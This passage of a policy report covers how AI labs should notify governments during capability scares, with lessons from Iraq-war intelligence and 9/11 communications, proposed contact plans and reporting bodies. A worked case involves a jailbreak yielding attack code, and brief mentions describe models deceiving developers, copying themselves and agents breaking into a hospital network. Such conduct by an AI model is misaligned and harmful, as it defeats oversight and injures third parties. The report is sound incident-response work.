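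Directive 203 has two sets of terms for seven ranges of probability, and ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix them. Britain's equivalent is the "probability yardstick" in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

| US terms | US range | Nearest UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
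| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
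| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Each American range starts where the previous one ends, while the British scale has gaps between its ranges and no term for an exactly even chance. A 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, a phrase that breaks Kent's rule about adjectives. A lab that sends the same page to both governments therefore needs to include the percentage.

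The ranges can also be too wide to guide the decisions officials have to make. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a weekend block on attack-code requests is worthwhile if the chance of a serious hazard is above 8 per cent. "Very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 per cent, so an official who hears only that phrase can't tell whether the block is worthwhile.

The psychologist David Budescu (2016) suggested to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reports on climate science, that authors use a standard word with its standard range, but give a narrower range when their data allow it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". A lab with good enough evidence could likewise say "very unlikely (8 to 12 per cent)".

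### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. A tossed coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and nobody expects to revise that figure. An engineer might also give a 50 per cent chance that an untested jailbreak works on ransomware, but one test could move the estimate to 5 or 95 per cent. Officials who know which kind of estimate they have can decide whether to wait for more evidence.

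Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that serious harm is unlikely" is easy to mishear, because "high" describes the confidence and "unlikely" describes the harm. Two sentences are clearer: "Serious harm is very unlikely (about 10 per cent). We have low confidence in that estimate, because we have tested only the partner's 20 programs."

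British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. They also explain where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

Explaining a confidence rating is probably more useful than the rating itself. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, found in a 2019 paper that ODNI's rule had not ended the confusion. Agencies used different criteria for confidence, and "moderate" seemed to have become the default. Some combinations of likelihood and confidence also make little sense, such as calling an invasion almost certain but with low confidence. If a lab reports low confidence, it should say what is missing and what test would help, so that officials don't have to guess what the label means.

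### What experiments have found

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries what the IPCC's probability words meant in sentences from its reports. People's answers were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than it should and "very unlikely" a higher one. Their answers moved closer to the intended meaning when the researchers put the numerical range beside the word. The pattern was similar across 17 languages.

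A glossary does not seem to be enough. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which people's interpretations strayed from the official definitions even when they had the definitions in front of them.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the terms from Directive 203 on 924 people online. Some saw each term's numerical range in brackets after it. Others could open a table of definitions or hover over the term to see its range, and a control group saw only the terms. On average, 66 per cent of answers in the brackets group matched the intended range, compared with 32 per cent in the control group. The table and the hover text made no substantial difference. Even with brackets, about a third of answers fell outside the intended range,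 so the briefer should still ask officials to repeat the figure back.

On a telephone call, the briefer can leave out the seven-point probability scale in Directive 203 and just say "about one in ten". An experienced analyst writing in The Cipher Brief says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he has written or edited used the directive's framework. He adds that some of the best intelligence work happens in quick emails and calls, where the scale rarely fits.

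Precise numbers can also carry information that broader categories lose. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world events. Rounding the forecasts into broader categories, including ones like those in Directive 203, consistently made them less accurate.

A simple calculation shows what rounding can do. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of 6 per cent is right, and an editor replaces it with 12.5 per cent, the middle of the "very unlikely" range. On the squared-error score that researchers often use for forecasts, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, this adds an average error of:

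(0.125 − 0.06)² ≈ 0.004

The average loss is tiny, but the change would raise the estimate past the 8 per cent needed for the weekend block. The tournament forecasters had much longer than an hour, so the study is weak evidence that a lab's first estimate would be precise enough for such differences to matter.

Developers may worry that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. The fall came mostly when the researchers described the uncertainty in words instead of giving a numerical range. That suggests a developer would lose less trust by saying "between 4 and 20 per cent" than by saying "there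 is considerable uncertainty".

These experiments tested members of the public, online volunteers and tournament forecasters, not officials under time pressure. An official in a scare has more at stake and may know the subject better, but has less time to read. The finding about brackets probably still applies, since officials in a hurry are even less likely to look up a definition. The finding about trust is harder to apply to them, because the BBC's readers had no reason to suspect somebody was hiding a danger from them.

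### How warnings disappeared before the Iraq war

A careful briefer can't control what happens when other people shorten the message. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, drawing on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which advises ministers. After the war, when no significant stocks of these weapons had been found, Lord Butler, a former cabinet secretary, led a review of the intelligence. In his press statement, included in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), he said the JIC's warnings about how little intelligence it had did not make it into the dossier.

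The descriptions of the evidence became steadily more confident:

| Document | Description of the intelligence |
|---|---|
| JIC assessment, 15 March 2002 | "Sporadic and patchy" |
| JIC assessment, 9 September | "Remains limited" |
| Public dossier, 24 September | "Cannot tell us about everything", but gives "a fuller picture" |
| Prime minister's statement, 24 September | "Extensive, detailed and authoritative" |

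The JIC had put its warnings in the body of its papers instead of the key judgements at the front. Experienced readers would have found them. The public had only the dossier, which explained that secrecy limited what the government could publish. People could easily have taken this to mean the government was holding back stronger evidence.

The famous 45-minute claim came from an intelligence report that gave an average of 20 minutes, and a maximum of 45, for moving chemical or biological munitions into place. The report did not make clear which munitions. JIC staff believed it meant short-range battlefield weapons, but they left that judgement out of their assessment. The government then wrote in the dossier that it judged that some chemical or biological weapons could be deployed within 45 minutes of an order, and some newspapers assumed this included ballistic missiles.

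According to the Iraq Inquiry, a later official investigation, specialists on the Defence Intelligence Staff objected to the words "we judge" and wanted "intelligence suggests". Their superiors didn't act on the objection, and the intelligence service withdrew the underlying report after the war. But "intelligence suggests" would have been only a small improvement, because a hurried reader might not notice the difference. The Butler Review proposed a fuller sentence, in which the government attributed the claim to a source and admitted that it did not know which weapons were involved.

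The Butler Review found no deliberate distortion. A warning can therefore drop out without anyone lying, as each person shortens the text for the next reader. The Iraq Inquiry agreed with Butler that it was a mistake to combine an assessment of evidence with an argument for a policy. A lab would make the same mistake if it mixed its test results with reasons for keeping its model online.

The same thing could happen within an hour in the worked case. An engineer tells the incident lead, "We've searched 60 per cent of the traffic and found no other account using the jailbreak, but we'd miss it if it were worded differently." The lead tells the duty officer, "No other users so far." The duty officer tells an official, "No misuse," and a cabinet secretary hears that the lab has checked and nobody else has used the jailbreak.

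A worst-case estimate can lose its label in the same way. The JIC had good reason to assume the worst about chemical weapons when soldiers might face them, but later assessments did not always make that assumption clear. If a lab's engineers describe the worst thing the jailbreak might allow, the briefer should label it a worst case every time and give the most likely case beside it.

The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) describes how the format of Joint Intelligence Committee assessments changed after the review. They now include an "Assessment Base" box that shows the extent and depth of the information behind them. If the committee can't agree, its chairman records the dissent on the face of the assessment. A lab could do the same when one of its engineers thinks the danger is much greater than the others do.

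Kent's office once had to produce tables of figures that were mostly guesswork, so it printed a warning in red across the tables themselves in case somebody separated them from the text. A lab can get much the same protection by stating a finding's limit in the same sentence as the finding. The limit in "We found no other account in 60 per cent of the traffic" is hard to drop by accident, whereas the next person can leave out a footnote without noticing.

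### Three sentences rewritten

A lab under pressure might easily say any of the sentences on the left at 15:00.

| Poor sentence | Better version |
|---|---|
| "We cannot rule out serious harm." | "We put the chance of serious harm at between 4 and 20 per cent. We have not tested harder programs. If our model solves them and rival models fail, we will raise that estimate." |
| "There is no evidence of misuse." | "We have searched 60 per cent of customer traffic since Tuesday's release and found no other account using this method. The search could miss different wording. It should finish at about 15:35." |
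| "The model is safe." | "The model is still running without new restrictions, and the jailbreak still works. We can block attack-code requests from unvetted customers within 20 minutes." |

"We cannot rule out serious harm" could mean a 1 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance, so it doesn't help officials choose a restriction. A more useful statement gives a range, which the lab gets by varying the assumptions in its earlier calculation. It also names the most important missing test and the result that would increase the lab's concern, so officials can ask the lab to run that test first.

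"There is no evidence of misuse" could mean that the lab has searched everything or that it hasn't started. The briefer should describe the search so that officials can judge how reassuring the statement is. If an AI model did the searching, the briefer should say so, and say whether a person has checked the results. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* reports that decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-based findings when sources that didn't use AI supported them. The decision-makers' technical knowledge of AI also varied greatly, so the briefer shouldn't assume that an official knows how such a search can fail.

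"The model is safe" combines a fact, a prediction and a recommendation to do nothing. The lab hasn't shown that the model is safe, and one more test could prove it isn't. The new version describes the model's current state, including that the jailbreak still works, and what the lab can do about it. If the lab thinks no restriction is necessary, it should recommend that separately and give its reasons.

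All three new versions are longer, but someone can read them aloud in under a minute.

### Do numbers give false precision?

An estimate made after an hour is partly a guess, and "10 per cent" can look like a measurement. PHIA uses words for this reason, since most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. Officials might also pass on the 10 per cent and drop the range, as others dropped the JIC's warnings. Dhami (2018) notes that people generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, especially when the uncertainty comes from gaps in their knowledge, so engineers may resist giving a number.

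The best evidence on whether numbers make decision-makers overconfident comes from survey experiments with national security professionals, though not during an emergency. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), those who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information than those who received words, the opposite of what overconfidence would produce. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate.

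In a scare, people at the lab make the estimates, so they need to guard against false precision. Two of them could write down their estimates separately before comparing them, which would expose the kind of disagreement Kent found on his board. If one writes 5 per cent and the other 20, the lab should report both figures instead of settling on 12.

A numerical range, with a separate sentence about confidence, expresses the same uncertainty more openly than a phrase such as "very unlikely". Directive 203 defines that phrase as 5 to 20 per cent, but many readers will assume it means something else.

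The range also helps officials see which decisions depend on the true figure. In the worked case, the range is 4 to 20 per cent, and a full suspension would not be justified even at 20 per cent, so officials don't have to settle whether the true figure is 9 or 12. The warning to software makers and the weekend block are worthwhile across most of the range but not at the bottom. Both impose little burden, so officials could reasonably go ahead with them while the lab tests harder programs.

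Sometimes the lab will have no basis even for a wide range. At 14:15 in the worked case, nobody has repeated the partner's result or searched the logs. The Butler Review concluded that the JIC had been right not to reach a judgement when the evidence was insubstantial, and a lab can likewise withhold an estimate for a few minutes. It should say, "We have no estimate yet but expect one by 15:00."

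## Whom should the developer call, and on what agreed terms?

The developer should call one government duty officer who answers at any hour and whose agency has agreed to inform the others. Both sides should agree beforehand on who may speak, how to check that a caller is genuine, and what the government may do with the information. As of December 2026, no American agency seems to have publicly taken on that role for AI emergencies, so a developer has to make many of these arrangements itself.

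### The calls on 11 September 2001

In 2001, the United States had a procedure for hijackings that relied on there being time to pass requests through several offices. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), controllers would alert their supervisors, who would pass the news up to headquarters at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Headquarters would ask the Pentagon for military help, the Pentagon would seek approval from the defence secretary's office, and orders would then go down to the air defenders.

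| Flight | Air defenders heard | Crash | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:37 | 8:46 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 9:03 | 9:03 | None |
| American 77 | 9:34, and only that it was missing | 9:37 | 3 minutes, with no word of a hijacking |
| United 93 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None |

The air defenders got nine minutes' warning because controllers in Boston ignored the procedure and phoned them directly. The defenders learned that American 77 was missing only because they had called another control centre about a different plane. When a manager in New York tried to report United 175, she was told that the regional managers were discussing a hijacked aircraft and refused to be disturbed.

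The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each ran a separate conference call. The commission found that before 10:00 none of the three included the right people from both the FAA and the Defense Department. Pentagon operators struggled to add the FAA because of faulty equipment and missing secure phone numbers. The FAA official who finally joined, at 10:17, had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions.

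At 9:21 the air defenders heard that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington, although it had hit the World Trade Center 35 minutes earlier. They sent up fighters from Virginia to meet it. The commission never found out where the mistake began. American 77 was flying towards Washington by then, but nobody had told the air defenders.

Better calls might not have saved anyone that morning, because the fighter pilots had very little time and no orders to shoot down an airliner. But many of the failures were ordinary ones an AI lab could repeat, such as a missing phone number or a manager too busy to take a call.

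A simple calculation shows the danger of a long chain. Suppose each person has a 90 per cent chance of passing a message on in time. If it has to go through four people, the chance that it arrives in time is:

0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent

A direct call has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the official. Adding an equally reliable deputy who uses a different phone network and isn't in the same meeting raises the chance of reaching at least one of them to 99 per cent.

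### The contact plan

| Element | At the lab | At the lead agency |
|---|---|---|
| Duty role | One number that somebody answers at all hours | The same |
| Deputies | Two, in different places | The same |
| Authority | May give any fact on the first page and apply restrictions agreed in advance | May accept the notice, start government tests and alert other agencies |
| Identity check | Hangs up and rings a stored number | The same |
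| Backup channel | Phones and accounts outside the company's network | A number that works if the agency's email is down |
| Secret material | Staff with security clearances and access to a secure room | An official who can decide what the lab may see |
| Onward notice | Gives the lead agency a list of everyone it has told | Informs the rest and reports back who has confirmed |

The plan lists roles rather than individuals because people go on holiday and change jobs. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or at least five to allow for illness. A lab can manage with fewer if its duty officers are on call from home.

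The lab's duty officer needs written authority to speak to officials without first asking a lawyer or the chief executive. The officer should be able to report test results and switch on a block that executives have already approved, but not admit legal fault or promise to withdraw a product. In June, Anthropic's chief executive argued with cabinet members on the Friday, but its senior technical staff didn't meet officials until the Monday. Leaders will always want to talk to each other in a crisis, but a second line between technical staff would let them compare evidence at the same time.

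Impostors are a serious risk because AI can imitate a voice. Someone posing as an official could ask for the exact wording of a jailbreak, and someone posing as the lab could get officials to investigate a theft that never happened. Whoever receives a call should therefore ring back on a number stored before the scare, never one given by the caller. Ringing back takes a minute or two. A code phrase is a useful second check if it has never been sent by email.

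The backup channel is for scares that turn out to be break-ins. An intruder who can read the company's email would learn what the company knows and when it plans to act. Duty officers should have phones that don't use the company's login system, and a printed list of numbers. They should also use the backup for real now and then, so that they find problems such as an expired password before an emergency.

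Some evidence may be secret. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) points out that someone who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act, although using AI to do so raises new legal questions. A developer that receives a report of such a capability should know in advance which government laboratory will run the test. It also needs staff with security clearances, because officials can't discuss secret evidence of misuse with anyone else at the company.

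The case for a single lead agency is that the lab's few experts can't brief eight bodies in an hour. That agency can fail, as FAA headquarters did, but a time limit deals with most of that risk. If the lead agency has not confirmed receipt after ten minutes, the duty officer calls the next agency on the list and tells it that the lead has not confirmed.

In the worked case, the lab states on its first page that it has not told other agencies. The lead agency's duty officer would see this at 15:00, call those agencies and send the lab the names of those who had confirmed. The lab could then add the names to its 15:45 update. If the government opened a conference call, the lead agency would run it and start by checking that someone from the lab and someone with the power to order a restriction were on the line.

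### Whom a developer can call now

American arrangements were still taking shape in December 2026. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA had published ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is "Notify Government". Hoefer writes that the guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near-misses with all three agencies. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and they deal with agents that break their limits. Hoefer contrasts this scope with the broader approach of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which also wants reports of jailbreaks.

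The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period, due to end on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the reporting system, is to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 12 November he described progress on national reporting standards to the Force, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The standards were apparently unfinished, and no form, phone number or definition of a reportable incident seems to be public.

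The Force's demands are much clearer than its procedures. Its leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the Force called disclosure a national security obligation. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the group has no statutory authority. But Michael vowed in an interview to use tools including export controls on labs that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

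| Recipient | What a developer can report there | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Control incidents and near-misses, voluntarily | Which of the three leads in an emergency |
| Super Intelligence Force | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents | The procedure and the definitions |
| Treasury-led clearing house | Software flaws that AI has found | Whether it would take a warning about a model |
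| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Little, but most scares fall below the threshold |
| New York's DIGIT office | The same, from 1 January 2027 | How the new office will work in practice |
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents | Whether a hack without severe harm qualifies |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities, through its working relations with labs | Who answers outside office hours |
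| Australian Signals Directorate | Cyber incidents, through a 24-hour hotline | Who would handle a scare that isn't a hack |

The Treasury's clearing house, which comes from the June executive order, is a hub for checking software flaws and deciding which to patch first, according to SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center*. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that a related group, announced in July, brings AI developers together with providers of essential services. Both would be useful if the three programs in the worked case resembled software that banks or hospitals run, but neither seems designed to decide whether the model itself is too dangerous to leave online.

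In Britain, a lab should also have the National Cyber Security Centre's number in case the scare involves hacking. OpenAI's email to Australia about the Medicare breach was late and went to an inbox for the public, which shows why a lab needs a named contact in every country where its models could do damage, even those without an AI reporting law.

No American body is the obvious leader. CISA has long run a round-the-clock operations centre, but Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it is missing from the government's latest AI security project. The National Security Council has often coordinated work on new technology, yet the June order gave it no role, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Companies' promises have also been vague about whom they would notify. Future of Life Institute's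 *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Anthropic's pledge to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs stronger protections.

Until Michael publishes his procedure, a lab should ask the Force in writing which duty officer to call, and keep a copy of the answer. It can call CAISSI, the federal testing centre, about technical evidence and CISA about any hack in progress. Federal agencies should be familiar with a one-hour deadline, since guidelines from 2017 told them to report their own cyber incidents to CISA within an hour of discovering them.

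### Proposals for a clearing house

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a more permanent arrangement in which a "finder", such as a lab, a contracted tester or an independent researcher, would report a dangerous ability to a government coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to reduce the harm. For a hacking ability, CISA might check the result and warn the National Security Council while the lab tightened its security. Finders would have one place to report, but agencies with expertise in each danger would still handle the response.

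They considered four homes for the coordinator. Events since then have changed the case for some of them.

| Candidate | Advantage in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Already received reports on powerful models | That reporting rule has gone, and the bureau runs the controls used against Anthropic |
| US AI Safety Institute, at NIST | AI expertise, and not a regulator | Now CAISSI, with a small budget |
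| CISA | Experience of sharing warnings with companies | Absent from the Force |
| Energy Department | Secure test facilities and nuclear expertise | Still strongest on nuclear dangers |

CAISSI looks like the best of the four to call about a capability scare, because its staff test models and can't fine anyone. A lab might hesitate to report bad news to the bureau whose licences could take its product offline. But CAISSI would need far more people. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that a coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Keeping one person on duty around the clock would take five of those staff, leaving ten to read up to 20 reports a week.

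One proposal is to save time by giving known reporters an electronic signature that automatically marks their reports as high priority. This would help in the worked case, where a partner with a good record could skip the queue. But an unknown researcher with a more important finding might have to wait behind that partner, so someone should still read a sample of the unsigned reports each day.

A health agency can deal with a biological threat and CISA with a cyber threat, but no agency is clearly responsible for a model that deceives its developer or copies itself. Under the proposal, the coordinator would handle those cases until it found a better-suited agency. That would be a lot of work for an office of 15, especially since recent scares have often been of this kind.

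Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, are more open to having several recipients. They suggest that cyber and biosecurity agencies might each receive reports in their own field, and that a developer might tell only some agencies about a dangerous ability. They judge a recipient on whether it can keep secrets, understand the evidence, act on it and remain impartial. Telling fewer agencies reduces the risk of leaks, but in the first hour a developer may not know which field the danger belongs to, so a single phone number is safer for the first call. The agency that answers can then limit who sees the technical details.

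Apollo Research's *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give the receiving agency more power. The agency would coordinate emergency containment, could demand information for an investigation, and could afterwards require AI companies to improve their security. A lab would probably be more guarded with such an agency than with CAISI, but an agency with no power to act has to pass an urgent case to another one, which adds a step.

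### Borrowing experts

A clearing house could keep a list of experts who have agreed to help at short notice, since it can't have a virologist, a power-grid engineer and a specialist in AI agents on every shift. CNAS (2025) names incident response among the capacities the government needs, and warns that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. The people best able to judge a lab's evidence may therefore work for that lab or its rivals.

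The experts' paperwork is as important as the list of whom to call. Each expert should already have a security clearance, an employer's permission and a signed statement of financial interests. University researchers and staff from the Energy Department's laboratories could examine the developer's trade secrets with fewer conflicts of interest than a rival's engineers. A rival's engineer could still run the partner's 20 test programs on the rival's own model, which would reveal nothing about how the developer built its product.

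O'Brien and colleagues recommend special hiring powers and flexible pay for permanent staff, but hiring is too slow to help once a scare has begun. Borrowed experts should take part in exercises beforehand, or they will spend the first hour learning who everyone is.

### Outside finders and victims

The partner in the worked case correctly wrote to the lab and the officials at once. Amazon told both Anthropic and the government in June, but by separate routes, so Anthropic had to guess which report the officials had read. A single message to both, with a reference number, would avoid that.

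Finders who know no officials also need a way to reach them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend published procedures for independent researchers, modelled on those for reporting software flaws. They warn that researchers without a trusted channel may go public too early and alert criminals. The lab's reply to a finder should include the lead agency's contact details in case the two disagree about how serious the finding is, even though sharing them may cause trouble for the lab.

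The lab should give each person who reports a jailbreak a case number, a named contact and a time for the next reply. In return, it can ask them to keep the exact jailbreak secret for a few days, but it shouldn't ask them not to talk to the government.

If an agent has broken into a third party's network, such as a hospital's, the hospital has to find and close the entry point immediately. One person at the lab should call the hospital while another calls the lead agency. The first caller should tell the hospital which systems the agent touched, what it took and how the lab stopped it. The hospital doesn't need to know why the model misbehaved, and it shouldn't have to sign anything before hearing the facts. The lab should also ask the hospital to preserve its records, because they may later contradict the lab's account.

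### Terms to settle beforehand

Cybersecurity teams label shared information under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how far recipients may pass it on. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, for example, is marked TLP:CLEAR.

| Marking | Who may see it | Possible use in a scare |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The wording of the jailbreak |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The first page |
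| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients | A warning for software makers to relay to customers |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community | General advice on spotting the attack |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public statement |

If the lab marks its first page AMBER+STRICT, the agency that receives it is not allowed to forward it to any other agency, which is the very problem a lead agency is supposed to solve. The lab should therefore attach a standing permission that lists the agencies allowed to read the page. The labels are also a convention without legal force, so they can't by themselves stop a court from ordering disclosure. American freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, and the lab should claim that exemption on the page.

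Trade secrets should rarely delay the first call. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an incident report that describes the dangerous use but omits the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. The first page in the worked case also omits these details. If officials later need them, the lab can show them to a smaller group.

At 14:50 in the worked case, the lab learns that a rival's model can produce the same attack code. The rival ought to know, but labs have worried that exchanging test results might break antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum drew up legal terms for such exchanges, and its members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats to models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and recipients may use the information only for safety and security. Calls between rivals should keep to those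 subjects and avoid prices or launch dates. If both models ought to go offline, officials should ask each company separately, because competitors that agree to withdraw their products together could be accused of collusion.

The Forum also wants voluntary sharing to be exempt from formal reporting duties, because companies would share less if it triggered them. This exemption is reasonable for a vague early suspicion, but it would be a bad reason to keep quiet about a jailbreak that somebody is already using.

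Sources disagree about when the main legal protection expires. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that give the government information about cyber threats. Constantin wrote in November that it would expire in December 2026, but Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, wrote on 8 December that Congress had let the protections lapse in January. A lab's lawyers should confirm whether the law is in force before anyone relies on it. Even if it is, it would do little for a report that a model can help make a biological weapon, because it covers information about cyber threats.

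### Protecting candour without excusing the company

A lab has a reason to keep its first notice vague if it fears the notice will become evidence against it. Developments in late 2026 strengthened that fear. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 3 December, the Justice Department told companies that it would prosecute AI misconduct and expected them to detect and fix problems quickly, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

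Four days later, the White House took the opposite approach. A memo dated 7 December gave agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and to propose ways of reducing the liability that such reports can bring. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they reported. The memo itself does not give labs immunity, and a lab that reported a scare the next day could not have relied on the proposals because they had not been written yet.

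The argument for protecting developers who report is that officials most need the facts that are awkward to disclose. Kolt and colleagues recommend safe harbours, like those in environmental and financial regulation, to protect companies from liability arising from reporting. They add that a duty to disclose safety tests may discourage some developers from testing rigorously, because a company can't be blamed for a result it never obtained.

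But companies already escape a good deal of scrutiny. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, hacked companies and the labs' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below their threshold, and the EU's rules did not require an independent investigation of it. Fischer and Presta add that American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an agent acting by itself. Adding broad immunity to these gaps could leave victims with nobody to hold responsible.

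Aviation offers a workable compromise. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement and normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation reported within ten days. Crimes and accidents get no protection, and the FAA can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere.

A lab asking officials for help can't be anonymous, but the rest of the arrangement could carry over. The government would agree not to use a prompt and honest first notice as evidence against the company. Investigators could still use logs and interviews with engineers to prove the same facts. The company would lose the protection if it misled officials or delayed the report, as OpenAI did for 29 days in the Medicare case, and it would still owe compensation to anyone it harmed. Kolt and colleagues also suggest penalties for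 negligent or deliberate misreporting. For a first notice, the penalties should apply only to deliberate misreporting, because some honest statements made within an hour will turn out to be wrong.

GovAI is mostly concerned with what happens after the emergency, when an independent investigator should find out why it occurred. Protecting the first page doesn't prevent that investigation, but it does make it slightly harder, since the notice may be the best record of what the company knew at 15:00. The investigator should therefore be able to read the notice and publish its lessons, even if a prosecutor can't use it in court.

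The lab can't grant itself these protections. One agency's promise may not bind the FTC, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, so the lab should ask each regulator for its position in writing. It should give officials the facts even without clear protection. If they later discover that it left out the worst fact, they will have strong reason to impose a harsher restriction, and Michael's threat of export controls suggests that silence carries a legal risk too.

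### What exercises should test

CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security in 2024, in which participants talked through invented emergencies. The first, in June, brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for four hours, and the second followed in September. CISA turned the lessons into its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which sets out what information companies should share about an incident, how to mark it and what CISA will do with it. The participants evidently felt they needed an agreed procedure for sharing. However, the playbook deals with attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, and it gives no measured response times, so it is weak evidence about how fast a lab and the government could handle a dangerous model.

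In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation by the investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, states that few organisations are prepared for AI failures. One of its exercises begins when a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos, just as governments are relying on it to judge a politically explosive video. The data scientist must work out whom to tell, so the exercise tests a contact plan better than a scenario in which the right officials are already present.

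A discussion can show that two agencies both expect the other to lead. Only a live test can show that a phone number is wrong. A lab and its lead agency could run these without warning:

| Surprise | What to measure | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| A real call at 3 am on a Sunday | Time until someone with authority answers | 5 minutes |
| A caller with a cloned voice asks for the jailbreak | Whether the duty officer rings back first | Every time |
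| The company's email and login system are "down" | Time to reach officials by the backup channel | 10 minutes |
| The lead agency doesn't answer | Time until the lab rings the next agency | 10 minutes |
| The first page contains an error | Share of readers who receive the correction | All, within 20 minutes |
| A finder reports through the public web form | Time until the report reaches the incident lead | 15 minutes |

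These targets are illustrative, and both sides should adjust them after the first attempt. The correction test is the one closest to the American 11 mistake. The organiser can plant a false statement in the first message, such as a claim that the weights are missing, and withdraw it ten minutes later. The organiser can then ask everyone at the end what they believe, to check whether the correction reached each official who received the alarm.

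The exercise should include the people who would decide in a real incident. If a deputy plays the cabinet secretary, nobody learns whether the secretary would wait for the lab's 15:00 answer or order a suspension at 14:20. Senior officials rarely have four hours free, but they could join for the 20 minutes when they have to choose.

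## Why would officials believe the developer, and what does a false alarm cost?

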